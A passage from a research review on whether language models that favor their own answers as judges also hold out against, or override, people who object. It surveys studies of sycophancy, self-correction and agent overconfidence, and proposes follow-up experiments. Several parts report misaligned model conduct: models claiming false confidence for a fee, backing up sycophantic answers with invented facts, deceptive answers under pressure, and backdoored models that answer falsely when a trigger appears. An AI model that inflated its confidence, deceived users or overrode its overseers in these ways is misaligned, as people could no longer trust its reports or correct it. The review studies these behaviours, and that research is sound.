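These experiments differ in what the model can check for itself. Gemma couldn't look up a city's latitude, so most of the information it had was its earlier answer and the adviser's. The models that wrote the IFEval drafts could check whether the text was in capital letters. If a model relies on its earlier answer mainly when it has nothing better, authorship should matter a lot in the latitude test and very little in the test with fixes, and it did. The even-number experiment also fits this explanation, because Gemma could easily check the planted answer and usually dropped it.

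If so, the engineer's model would be most likely to favor its own function when she makes a claim without showing evidence. If she points to the line that drops the last invoice, who wrote that line should matter much less.

The explanation is still a guess, since the experiments also used different models and measures. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) complicates it, having found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they did correct when the same errors came from outside. This blind spot averaged 64.5%.

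But nobody had objected in that test. Models caught more of their own errors when the researchers added a word such as "But" or "However", which suggests that they missed errors more because they didn't check than because they were confident there were none. An objection from the engineer might have the same effect as the added word. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends having models review their work in a new conversation to avoid this blind spot, but doesn't measure whether avoiding it is why the new conversation helps.

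The failures in Jiang's experiment probably have more to do with difficulty. It is easier to see that a calculation is wrong than to produce the right one, and a model can send the engineer a second broken function without treating the first as correct. Failing to correct an answer after feedback is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence, and even weaker evidence that a model would override her.

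Newer models use feedback well on easier corrections. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6% of flawed answers with feedback and 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B repaired 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without. However, the researchers had planted the errors in answers from OpenAI's o3, so the models weren't correcting their own work. The improvement over Jiang's results could come from using another model's answers, from newer models or from easier errors.

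The same study, by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, found a link between judging and correcting even when a model judged answers it hadn't written. Gemini 3 Flash chose between a corrected and an uncorrected answer, both revised by Qwen3-8B. It chose the corrected one 87.7% of the time when it had been able to repair the same error without feedback, but 72.2% when it had needed feedback. This fits the blind-spot explanation, in which judging and correcting fail together without any self-preference.

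## Do models that favor themselves as judges hold out against people?

Most of the studies so far tested either grading or disagreement, but Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested the same models on both in *Challenging the Evaluator*. They wanted to know why models that grade well give in so easily to users. They gave eight models from 2024 and 2025 the same pair of conflicting answers twice, once to judge side by side and once with one answer as the model's own and the other as a user's objection.

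### The same disagreement in both roles

Each model first answered multiple-choice questions on common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. Kim and Khashabi then paired its answers with conflicting ones from other models. They chose the pairs so that the model's own answer was right in about half of them and the other answer was right in the rest.

In the judge condition, the model saw both answers with their reasoning but without authors' names, and had to say which was correct. In the conversation condition, the chat continued from the model's own answer with a message that gave the other model's full reasoning and asked for a final choice. A judge that backs its own wrong answer shows illegitimate self-preference, and a model that keeps that answer in the conversation has rejected a correct objection. The table shows the percentage of answers each model kept.

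| Model | Wrong answers, judging | Wrong answers, after objection | Right answers, judging | Right answers, after objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.3 | 51.0 | 86.6 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.3 | 51.9 | 83.7 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 58.9 | 54.4 | 77.7 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.5 | 53.4 | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.4 | 19.4 | 74.3 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3 | 8.4 | 56.6 | 19.7 |
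| Llama 4 Scout | 28.7 | 10.9 | 64.5 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.4 | 19.7 | 43.9 | 33.5 |
| Average | 44.4 | 33.6 | 69.0 | 54.8 |

(These figures are slightly too high, because they count a switch to some third answer as keeping the first. That happened in about 1% to 3% of cases.)

Seven of the eight models kept fewer answers after the objection than they did as judges. The drop averaged 14 points for right answers and 11 for wrong ones, so the conversation made the models more compliant without making them better at finding their mistakes. The gaps for the three Llama models are large enough to trust, but some of the smaller gaps are doubtful. For example, Kim and Khashabi mark GPT-4.1 mini's 4.5-point gap on right answers as significant, but a gap that size would not be significant by the test they used with only about 238 questions.

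GPT-4o mini is the exception. It kept more of its answers in the conversation, including the wrong ones. It also had the largest excess of rejected fixes to its own drafts in Guey and Bougault's test, although that excess was under 5 points and could easily be noise.

### Do the same models keep wrong answers in both roles?

If self-preference predicts holding out, the models that keep the most wrong answers as judges should also keep the most after an objection. They do to some extent, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between the two columns of wrong answers. With eight models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 9% of the time.

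Even that overstates the evidence, because the correlation comes entirely from the difference between two groups of models. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini keep many wrong answers in both roles, while the Llama models and GPT-4.1 nano keep few. Within each group, the models with more self-preference tend to hold out less. The evidence is therefore closer to a comparison of two cases than of eight.

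The two groups could differ for reasons unrelated to self-preference. Each model faced its own mistakes, and a strong model's mistakes are probably harder to spot, both when it judges and when someone objects. Some models may also change their answers less in general. After an objection, models that kept more wrong answers also tended to keep more right ones, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The experiment also had no evaluator quality baseline, so self-preference may not be why the judges backed their own wrong answers.

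The paper doesn't mention swapping the order of the answers, so order may also have affected the results. GPT-4.1 nano chose the other model's answer in 66% of its judgments, and still chose it 56% of the time when it was wrong. A bias toward whichever answer comes second would explain this better than a bias against its own answers.

Llama 3.3 70B fits the conjecture worst. Despite its large surplus in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, it kept only 8.4% of its wrong answers after an objection, the lowest share of any model. It also kept few wrong answers as a judge in this experiment, so the two studies differ on how much it favors itself.

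### The wording of the objection

Kim and Khashabi also presented the same conflicting answer in other ways, some impersonal and some casual. These are the averages over the eight models.

| What the model saw | Wrong answers kept | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers, as a judge | 44% | 69% |
| The other answer alone, impersonally | 68% | 84% |
| The other answer with half its reasoning | 48% | 66% |
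| The other answer with all its reasoning | 34% | 55% |
| A short comment on where the reasoning goes wrong | 41% | 62% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 36% | 58% |
| "The answer should be C." | 7% | 24% |

The same model can favor its own answer or abandon it, depending on the message. Across all the pairs, the models' own answers were right 48% of the time, but as judges the models chose them 56% of the time, which is mild self-preference. When a user flatly stated another answer, the models kept their own only 16% of the time.

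The wording of the objection also affects how well a model's behavior as a judge predicts whether it holds out against people. Across the six kinds of objection, the rank correlation between holding out and keeping wrong answers as a judge ranges from 0.14 for the short comment to 0.71 for "The answer should be C." All six correlations are positive, but a study that used only one kind of objection could have found anything from a weak correlation to a strong one.

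The models did respond to the quality of the argument. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 319 of the pairs. On average, it rated the objections that had persuaded a model as slightly better reasoned than the model's own answer, and the objections that had failed as worse. An engineer who explains her objection well should therefore persuade a model more often than one who explains it badly, although one who merely sounds certain may persuade it most often.

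### One scale for self-bias and sycophancy

*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) introduces a measure of how much a model favors itself or others when they disagree. In the main setup, copies of one model answer a question, then each copy sees its own answer beside another copy's and answers again. When the two initial answers differ, conformity is how often the copy adopts the other's answer, and obstinacy is how often it repeats its own.

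The gap between conformity and obstinacy isn't a bias by itself, because the model may have good grounds for believing one of the answers. Choi and colleagues therefore describe the model as giving each possible answer some weight of belief. Seeing an answer adds to its weight: w_other if it came from the other copy and w_self if it was the model's own. The model then chooses each answer in proportion to its total weight, which gives:

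conformity − obstinacy = [(belief in the other's answer − belief in its own) + (w_other − w_self)] / total weight

Without labels showing which answer is its own, the model can't weight the answers differently based on whose they are, so only the difference in belief remains. The identity bias coefficient is the gap with labels minus the gap without them. A positive value means the labels push the model toward the other's answer (sycophancy), and a negative value means they push it toward its own.

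For example, suppose a model gives a weight of 6 to its own answer, 3 to the other's and 1 to everything else. With labels, it adds 1 to its own answer and 4 to the other's, so each has 7 out of 15 and the model would keep or switch equally often. Without labels, it adds 2.5 to each, so its own answer has 8.5 out of 15 and the other's has 5.5, a gap of −0.20. The identity bias coefficient is therefore 0.20. The model looks impartial with labels only because sycophancy offsets its justified belief in its own answer.

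Choi and colleagues tested five open models of up to 32 billion parameters on four sets of questions. The coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and question set. Both exceptions were from Mistral-7B, and only the one on school math was sizable (−0.145). Qwen2.5-32B had the largest positive value, on medical questions. With labels, it adopted the other copy's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%, a gap of 0.608. Without labels, the gap was 0.024.

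Much of this deference did harm. Without the labels, Qwen2.5-32B switched from right medical answers to wrong ones 64.3% less often, but corrected wrong answers only 14.9% less often.

Telling a model that an answer is its own therefore seems to have opposite effects when it judges and when it debates. The label "your own selection" raised judges' scores in Chae and colleagues' experiment, while a similar label in these debates made models more willing to abandon the answer. The experiments used different models, but three of Choi's were also tested with the evaluator quality baseline, so we can compare them directly there.

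| Model | Surplus for own wrong answers, knowledge questions | Identity bias coefficient, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 points | 0.307 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3 points | 0.408 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17.1 points | 0.584 |

The more a model favored itself as a judge, the more it deferred in debate, which is the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. This is only a hint, because it rests on three models.

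The coefficient also measures a net effect, like a judge's total bias. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma gave too much weight both to an answer it could see was its own and to advice against that answer. Errors like these could cancel out, so a model that handles both kinds of evidence badly could still have a coefficient of zero.

### Does a person get more deference than a copy?

The peers in those debates were models, so the results may not apply to the engineer. The extra influence of experts that Bajaj and Tiganj found on reading questions also appeared on other kinds of questions. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, models followed a wrong answer 39.0% of the time when nine experts gave it, compared with 15.5% when nine other models did. On moral judgments, the figures were 63.9% and 38.7%.

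For Llama 3.3 70B, they also measured how far the advice moved the model's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of an answer. A wrong answer from nine experts moved the log-odds by 7.97, compared with 3.70 from nine other models and 2.31 from nine friends. A model that was 99% sure of the right answer would end up about 3% sure after hearing from the experts, 71% after the models and 91% after the friends.

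Nine experts who agree are strong evidence, so Llama's drop from 99% to 3% is less gullible than it sounds. By Bayes' rule, the drop would be justified if the experts were independent and each was right 71% of the time. The same calculation gives 60% for the other models and 56% for friends. Llama therefore treated a friend as only slightly better than a coin toss. It may have underrated even the experts, unless it allowed for them making the same mistakes. So a model could be sycophantic toward an engineer it thinks is an expert, but overconfident when the same engineer doesn't mention her job.

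Attributing a suggestion to an expert doesn't affect every model the same way. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a wrong suggestion to questions, presented as the opinion of either the user or a Stanford professor. When Qwen2.5-7B answered without reasoning, it adopted the user's suggestion on 38% of the questions it otherwise got right, and the professor's on 84%. But when Llama 3.1 8B reasoned first, it adopted the user's suggestion slightly more often than the professor's.

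In both of these experiments, the models had no earlier answer to defend. Choi's debates gave them one, but involved no person.

### Both traits in newer models

In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that writes and scores behavioral tests automatically. They used it to measure self-preference and a kind of sycophancy in 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each score is the share of 100 test conversations in which the behavior was clearly present.

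In the self-preference test, a model had to choose the best of several options, such as abstracts for a research paper. One option was supposedly its own, and none was clearly better than the others. The sycophancy test measured whether the model encouraged delusional beliefs that a simulated user expressed over five turns, such as being able to talk to a pet by telepathy.

Anthropic's published scores show no simple relationship between self-preference and sycophancy. Claude Opus 4.5 favored itself in 43% of tests and was never sycophantic. Most GPT models had similar self-preference scores, between 53% and 61%, but their sycophancy scores ranged from 9% to 52%. Kimi K2 Thinking scored only 2% on sycophancy but at least 42% on every other behavior tested, including self-preference.

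This is weak evidence about whether models hold out against people, because a model can refuse to humor a delusion and still abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Claude Opus 4.1 also wrote the tests, played the users and scored the results. Its scores agreed well with people's on 40 conversations (a correlation of 0.86), but self-preference could easily have biased the scores it gave Claude models.

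Two smaller results from Gupta and colleagues are more relevant to the question. Self-preference tended to drop when the conversation lasted more than one turn, because the model had a chance to take back a biased choice. It also dropped when Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer. The model recognized the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, rather than choosing other options more evenly. Noticing a conflict of interest is useful when grading, but it wouldn't help the model work out whether the engineer is right about the invoices.

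### Short replies can make a model look stubborn

The results also depend on how long a model can think before it answers an objection. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to every answer, right or wrong. Lee varied how long a reply the model could write before its final choice.

When its replies were limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers after an objection and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, which let it finish most replies, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. The objection lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points under the short limit and raised it by 5.7 points under the long one. A study that used the short limit would have concluded that the model mostly ignores correct objections.

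Whether an objection helps depends on three numbers. If a model is right at first with probability a, corrects a share c of its wrong answers and gives up a share k of its right ones, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

The change is positive when a is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that threshold is 76%, and the model started at 66%, so its accuracy rose. A more accurate model has fewer mistakes to fix and more right answers to lose, so the same c and k could lower its accuracy.

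The results for OLMo-2 7B show how misleading the measurement can be. The model never changed an answer when it had to give one immediately, but when it wrote full replies on the same test, it corrected 33.7% of its wrong answers and abandoned 19.7% of its right ones.

Kim and Khashabi's comparison has a problem because its two roles allowed different amounts of reasoning. As a judge, the model was asked to analyze both answers first, but in the main objection it was asked to reply with only a letter. The casual messages, as printed in the paper, didn't restrict the reply. That may partly explain why "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." changed many more answers than the same letter presented impersonally. Some of the apparent effect of a person objecting may come from the model having more room to reason.

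Lee's results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters and a single objection that gave no reason. Reply length might matter less when an engineer points to the faulty line, because the model has less to work out.

### Could a model yield and still be sure?

The models that favored themselves as judges mostly gave way to users, often when they shouldn't have, so their self-preference didn't make them hold out. This could count as evidence that self-preference doesn't predict overconfidence in disagreements with people. But developers train models to be agreeable, so a model may give way while still assigning high probability to its original answer. If so, its grading would reflect confidence that doesn't show in conversation, and that confidence would affect its responses to users once it became less agreeable.

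Some evidence suggests that models can yield to users against their own judgment. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) presented Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 with 60 disputes, such as an argument between roommates over dishes. The prompt gave both sides and identified which was the user's. They also showed each model the verdict that a copy of it had reached without knowing which side the user was on. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83% of the time when that verdict favored the user and 76% when it didn't. For Qwen, the figures were 94% and 89%. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic.

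The difference is modest, and a model might have other reasons to doubt a copy that saw less than it did. The disputes were also between the user and someone else, so the model had no answer of its own to defend. But the results show that a model can side with a user without being persuaded.

Lee found something similar with factual questions. After an objection that contained no argument, Qwen3-4B gave up 11.3% of the right answers it had held with at least 90% confidence, even with full replies. Some agreement was only verbal, since OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies by conceding something to the user but changed its answer far less often.

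However, a model that was highly confident before an objection may not have stayed confident after it. Lee read each final answer from the model's probabilities after its reply, and by then those probabilities favored another option. Feng and colleagues estimated which answer each layer favored in three small models. When the prompt contained a user's or a professor's suggestion, the last layer leaned toward it before the model began its reply, so any firm belief in the original answer that remained was not in that layer. Lee does cite earlier studies in which the right answer often survived in the middle layers, but a trace of an answer there doesn't amount to overconfidence in it.

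Feng and colleagues also describe "masking", but they mean nearly the reverse, that reasoning can hide sycophancy. Reasoning usually made the models less sycophantic, though not Claude 3.5 Sonnet on factual questions. When models still yielded, they sometimes supported the user's suggestion with calculation errors, invented facts or one-sided arguments, which made yielding look like honest reasoning. Nothing suggests that the models privately stayed sure of their first answers.

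Telling a model to stop agreeing doesn't reliably reveal a hidden belief. By default, GPT-4.1 strongly favored the user's side of a dispute. When Christian and Mazor told it not to be sycophantic, it favored the other side instead, with a bias about two-thirds as large. This took it well past the verdict it reaches when it doesn't know which side is the user's, so the instruction did more than remove the bias toward the user. If an engineer writes "don't just agree with me," the model's disagreement may be no better a guide to its confidence than its agreement was.

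The masking reply also risks making the conjecture impossible to test, because a model would count as overconfident whether it held out or yielded. To support the reply, researchers would have to show that a model's confidence stays too high after it yields, using some measure other than the answer it gives the user, and none of these studies did that.

Even so, it is reasonable to worry about what a model's agreement hides, because suppressing sycophancy can make a model stubborn whether or not it was confident underneath. Lee changed the internal activity of Qwen3-4B to make it keep right answers when challenged. The share of right answers it gave up fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and its overall accuracy did not improve. The model had to answer without reasoning in that test. With longer replies, giving up right answers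 and correcting wrong ones seemed to have separate causes. A developer who trains a model to resist challenges, and checks only that it keeps its right answers, could still end up with one that also keeps its wrong answers and tells the engineer to merge the broken function.

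## Does confidence lead a model to override a person, and is it sincere?

A model that tells the engineer to merge the function over her objection must treat its own view as decisive. This is different from being confident that the function works, and either can occur without the other.

### When confidence turns into action

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured both steps in eight models. The models predicted decisions that people had made, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then either acted on the prediction or passed the case to a person. If p is the probability that the prediction is right, acting on it costs (1 − p) × (cost of an error) on average. A model should therefore act only when:

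p > 1 − (cost of asking) / (cost of an error)

If merging a broken function is four times as bad as having the engineer test it first, the model should merge only when it is more than 75% confident that the function works. After her objection it should be 63% confident, so it should let her test it. A model that is 95% confident will merge instead. But a model with a threshold of 55% would merge at either level of confidence, and one with a threshold of 99% would let her test it at either. Overconfidence changes what the model does only if the threshold lies between the confidence it should have and the confidence it has. So an override alone doesn't show whether the agent was too confident or too willing to act.

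DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the thresholds by giving each model hints with a stated accuracy and finding the accuracy at which it would act on half of the cases. The thresholds ranged from 53% to over 100%. A threshold over 100% means the model would pass on most cases even if the hint were always right. They then removed the hints and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its behavior. These self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, compared with true accuracies of 75% to 80%, and were largely unrelated to the thresholds. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate but a threshold above 100%. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate was about right on average, but it had the lowest threshold, 53%.

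Training can correct a model's decision threshold even if its confidence estimates remain unreliable. After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to work out the expected costs, it made the right choice almost every time when the prompt stated an accuracy. When it had to estimate the accuracy itself, it chose correctly about 84% of the time, because it made up the figures.

Confidence affects whether models answer a question or decline it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, let models decline to answer multiple-choice questions. In Gemma 3 27B, they found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated confident from unconfident answers, and shifted the activity along it. The model declined 66.5% of the questions when they shifted it toward low confidence and 7.0% when they shifted it toward high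 confidence. The shift did not add to the model's knowledge, and its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

They estimate that about two-thirds of the effect came from changes in the model's confidence and a quarter from changes in its rule for acting on that confidence. This split is uncertain because they chose the direction by comparing the model's confidence in its answer with the probability it gave to declining, so the direction may partly reflect willingness to answer. Declining a question is also easier than yielding to someone who disagrees.

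Some models defer even when they are confident, and even when deferring is certain to lower their score. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026), seven open models could answer a question themselves or give up points for an expert's answer. A right answer earned 1 point, whether it came from the model or the expert. At the highest penalty for waiting, 1.5 points, even a correct expert answer left the model with −0.5 points or less, while a wrong answer of its own scored 0. The models still consulted the expert in 21% to 94% of cases. When the penalty was only 0.1 points, Qwen3-32B consulted the expert on 84% of the questions it was most confident about, although the expected scores justified doing so on at most 5%.

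Poor arithmetic may explain part of this. In a separate test that gave the accuracies and costs as numbers, the models picked the better option only 59% to 69% of the time. The models might also defer less to an ordinary user, since models in Bajaj and Tiganj's study gave much more weight to experts.

### Agents that expect to succeed

Coding agents tend to be far too confident in their work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software tasks. For each attempt, they asked other agents built on the same model how likely it was to succeed. One agent saw only the task, a second assessed the work in progress, a third reviewed the finished patch (the proposed code change), and a fourth had to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate. The table shows the agents' average predictions.

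| Model | Tasks solved | Before the attempt | Three-quarters through | Finished patch | Finished patch, after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Confidence fell partway through by similar amounts in successful and failed attempts, so the drop was of little use in telling them apart. Claude's confidence even fell slightly more in the successful ones.

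Telling the models to look for bugs lowered their predictions that a patch was correct by 12 to 15 points. In one task, a patch was supposed to make a book website's search return an extra field. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that later code would leave the field out of the response, and gave the patch, which did fail, a 25% chance. But GPT's predictions fell about equally for good and bad patches, so the instruction made it less confident without helping it spot failures. Gemini and Claude lowered their predictions more for bad patches, although with 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance. An engineer who tells a model only that something is wrong might likewise make it doubt its good code as much as its bad code.

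The reviewers saw each patch as a proposal, not as their own earlier turn, so ownership bias can't explain their overconfidence. To test whether self-preference could, Kaddour and colleagues also had GPT and Gemini review each other's patches, with a sample of only 25. GPT gave its own model's patches a 74% chance of being correct and Gemini's 51%. Gemini gave its own model's patches 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, which may partly reflect a real difference in quality, since GPT solved more of the 100 tasks and the comparison didn't match patches for quality.

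Both judges were overconfident about both sets of patches, so Kaddour and colleagues conclude that self-preference doesn't explain the problem. The study also gives slight evidence against the conjecture that self-preference predicts overconfidence, because Gemini rated its rival's patches above its own yet was more overconfident than GPT on the full set of tasks (by 55 points, compared with about 38). But two models are too few to establish a pattern. The study also measured only confidence, and it couldn't show whether the agents would override a person because nobody disagreed with them or made a decision they could overrule.

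### Is the confidence sincere?

A model may state 95% confidence because that is its estimate, because training rewarded it for sounding sure, because it is playing a role, or because it gains something by sounding sure. Here, confidence is sincere if it matches the estimate that guides the model's other behavior, whether or not the model has feelings of conviction.

If confidence is strategic, it should fall when the model has nothing to gain from it. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) had a language model play an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, even if it then fails. The user decides after the agent claims high or low confidence, and she learns how well it does only if she gives it the task. The researchers told the model its true chance of success, so it couldn't have overestimated its chances by mistake. It still claimed high confidence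 on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail.

In their analysis of the game, honesty doesn't last because a user who trusted every report would blame a failure on bad luck, so the agent would lose nothing by bluffing.

On real math questions, where the model had to estimate its own chances, it was 9.6 points overconfident when asked directly and 19.2 points overconfident in the game. About half of its overconfidence in the game therefore came from the incentive. The other half may be sincere, but it could also be a habit of sounding sure that the model learned in training and would keep without an incentive. The game shows that a model can inflate its confidence for an explicit fee, but not that a model does so when an engineer questions its code.

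#### Bets

Bets reverse the incentive to overstate confidence, because a model that does so should lose. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models accepted or declined roughly as their stated chances of success implied they should, but those chances were too high. This fits sincere overconfidence better than pretended confidence. However, the money was imaginary, and the models gave both an estimate and a decision on each contract, so they may have kept the two consistent.

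Experience sometimes changed the decisions more than the estimates. After a few contracts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half of later ones, which was the right share, but its stated chances fell much less. A model can therefore become more cautious while remaining overconfident. GPT-4.1 barely changed its decisions or its estimates.

An even bet also can't separate moderate from extreme confidence, since a model should accept it at 63% as well as at 95%. A bet that wins $1 or loses $4 could separate them, because it is worth taking only above 80%. But a model might decline that bet because it is risk-averse, even if its confidence is above 80%.

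In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models chose how many imaginary coins to bet on whether other models would answer questions correctly. They were right on 168 of their 170 largest bets but on only 74% of their smallest, so the size of a bet can carry real information about confidence. But these models had no answers of their own to defend, and the models in Prasad and Nguyen's debates bet privately on whether they would win, not on whether they were right.

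#### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Comparing a model's stated confidence with the probabilities it gives to its answers seems like a more direct test of sincerity, but the two often disagree for ordinary reasons. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared them in 30 open models and found an average correlation of only 0.135 across individual questions, partly because both measures often bunch near the top of the scale, leaving little variation to compare. Prompts that began with remarks such as praise or criticism could raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the probabilities.

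A mismatch is therefore weak evidence that a model is faking confidence. Researchers also disagree about which measure is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that comparing the same answers with a different method can change the result.

A model's stated confidence can also guide its behavior when it differs from the confidence implied by its probabilities. In all four models that Kumaran and colleagues analyzed, stated confidence helped predict which questions a model would decline to answer, even after they accounted for its probabilities. This was true even though stated confidence was worse than the probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If the engineer's model reports 95% confidence but its probabilities imply 70%, the 95% could still reflect something that affects its behavior.

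#### Asking again in a new conversation

A model playing a role may give a different estimate once the role is gone. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely each of their answers was to be true and how firmly they could defend it. When told to give false answers with maximum certainty, Qwen3-32B rated its ability to defend them at 85% on average, but their chance of being true at only 5%. How firmly a model argues can therefore be a poor guide to how likely it thinks its answer is to be true.

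Models also gave low estimates when they hadn't been told to lie. In scenarios that put Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash under pressure or gave them conflicting goals, another model labeled some of their answers deceptive. Asad and colleagues showed the two models their own answers in a new conversation, without the original instructions. The models' average estimates of the probability that an answer was true ranged from 16% to 56% for the answers labeled deceptive and from 77% to 81% for the rest. If the engineer's model became much less confident in its function in a new conversation, it might have been playing a role in the first one, but ownership bias could also cause the drop.

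If the estimate stays high, the confidence might be sincere, but training can also produce a high estimate. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. Two of these models rated their false answers 84% and 87% likely to be true. Without the trigger, they answered at least 90% of the same questions correctly. Both models seemed to believe the false answers when the trigger was present.

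#### When nobody is there to persuade

A model's behavior when it works alone can be better evidence of its confidence than what it says in an argument. If it tells an engineer that it is 95% sure a function works, but runs several extra tests before using that function in its own work, it may be less confident than it claims. If it builds on the function without checking, its stated confidence looks more sincere. But a cautious model might test code it trusts, and a model told to save time might skip testing code it doubts. Its behavior depends on both its confidence and how much confidence it needs before acting, so researchers would need to measure both.

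These tests measure the model's confidence in its answer, not whether it sincerely believes that its view should settle the matter. If a model believes this because it thinks the more accurate party should decide, it should defer more often to a more accurate expert. You et al. raised the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% when consulting was free. Based on expected score, the models should have consulted the expert 42 to 72 percentage points more often. The actual changes ranged from a 4-point drop to a 6-point rise, so how often these models defer seems to depend little on who is more likely to be right.

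## Which experiments would test the link?

The closest existing test, by Kim and Khashabi, used only eight models and scripted objections, and did not control for wrong answers that look right. Three experiments could improve on it. The first would compare many models, the second would follow individual answers from grading into a dispute, and the third would change a model's self-preference to see whether its behavior toward people also changes.

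### Comparing many models

1. Each model answers questions with known answers, half of them for the grading test and half for disputes. Separate halves keep an unlucky set of questions from distorting both scores.
2. On the grading half, researchers measure the model's surplus, the self-preference that remains after the evaluator quality baseline.
3. People answer the other half on their own and write down their reasons. The researchers know from similar questions how often each person is right, and they tell the model.
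4. Where a person and the model disagree, the model reads the person's answer and reasons, then states its confidence in both answers.
5. The model's overconfidence is its average confidence in its own answer minus the share of these disputes in which it was right.

Asking a model how confident it is in each of the two answers is a useful check, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models' confidence in mutually exclusive answers added up to far more than 100%. Every model can face the same recorded objections, so the study doesn't need many people. A smaller set of live conversations would show whether using recordings changes the result.

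Researchers should compute the score separately for each subject, because an average can hide large errors. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated overall in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's study, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments.

The analysis has to control for ability, since more capable models tend to have larger surpluses and may also argue differently. It also has to control for sycophancy, which could be measured by the share of right answers a model abandons when someone merely says "I don't think that's right". That share should come from separate questions, because controlling for a share taken from the same disputes could remove part of the effect being tested.

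These controls can remove most of a correlation. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) paired agents to make risky decisions together. Agents that gave more weight to their partners were slightly less self-serving when they divided credit and blame, with a correlation of −0.15. Controlling for the distance between the partners reduced the correlation to −0.04, which was no longer significant.

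#### How many models?

A standard approximation gives the number of models needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the two-sided 5% level:

n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh r)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The function artanh stretches the scale so that sampling error is about the same size for every correlation. For r = 0.5 it gives 0.549, so the study needs about 29 models. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 requires about 85. Each control variable requires roughly one more model. With 16 models, the number in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, a study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.65 or more.

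Noisy measurements make this harder. The reliability of a measure is the share of the differences between models that is real and not noise, and the correlation a study can expect to see is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.7, a true correlation of 0.5 shows up as about 0.30.

| True correlation | Reliability of self-preference | Reliability of overconfidence | Expected correlation | Models needed |
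|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 87 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 58 |

A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for self-preference. Across the 11 judges in the earlier table, the surpluses on math, knowledge and coding correlate with each other at 0.35 to 0.64, with an average of 0.50. If all three tests measure the same general tendency, each has a reliability of about 0.5, and their average has a reliability of about 0.75. Running all three would therefore reduce the number of models needed by about 30.

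Measuring overconfidence with a reliability of 0.7 takes about 55 disagreements per model if the models' true scores typically differ from the average by 10 points. Getting that many would take about 145 questions at the earlier example's rate of 38 disagreements per 100.

#### Why related models count for less

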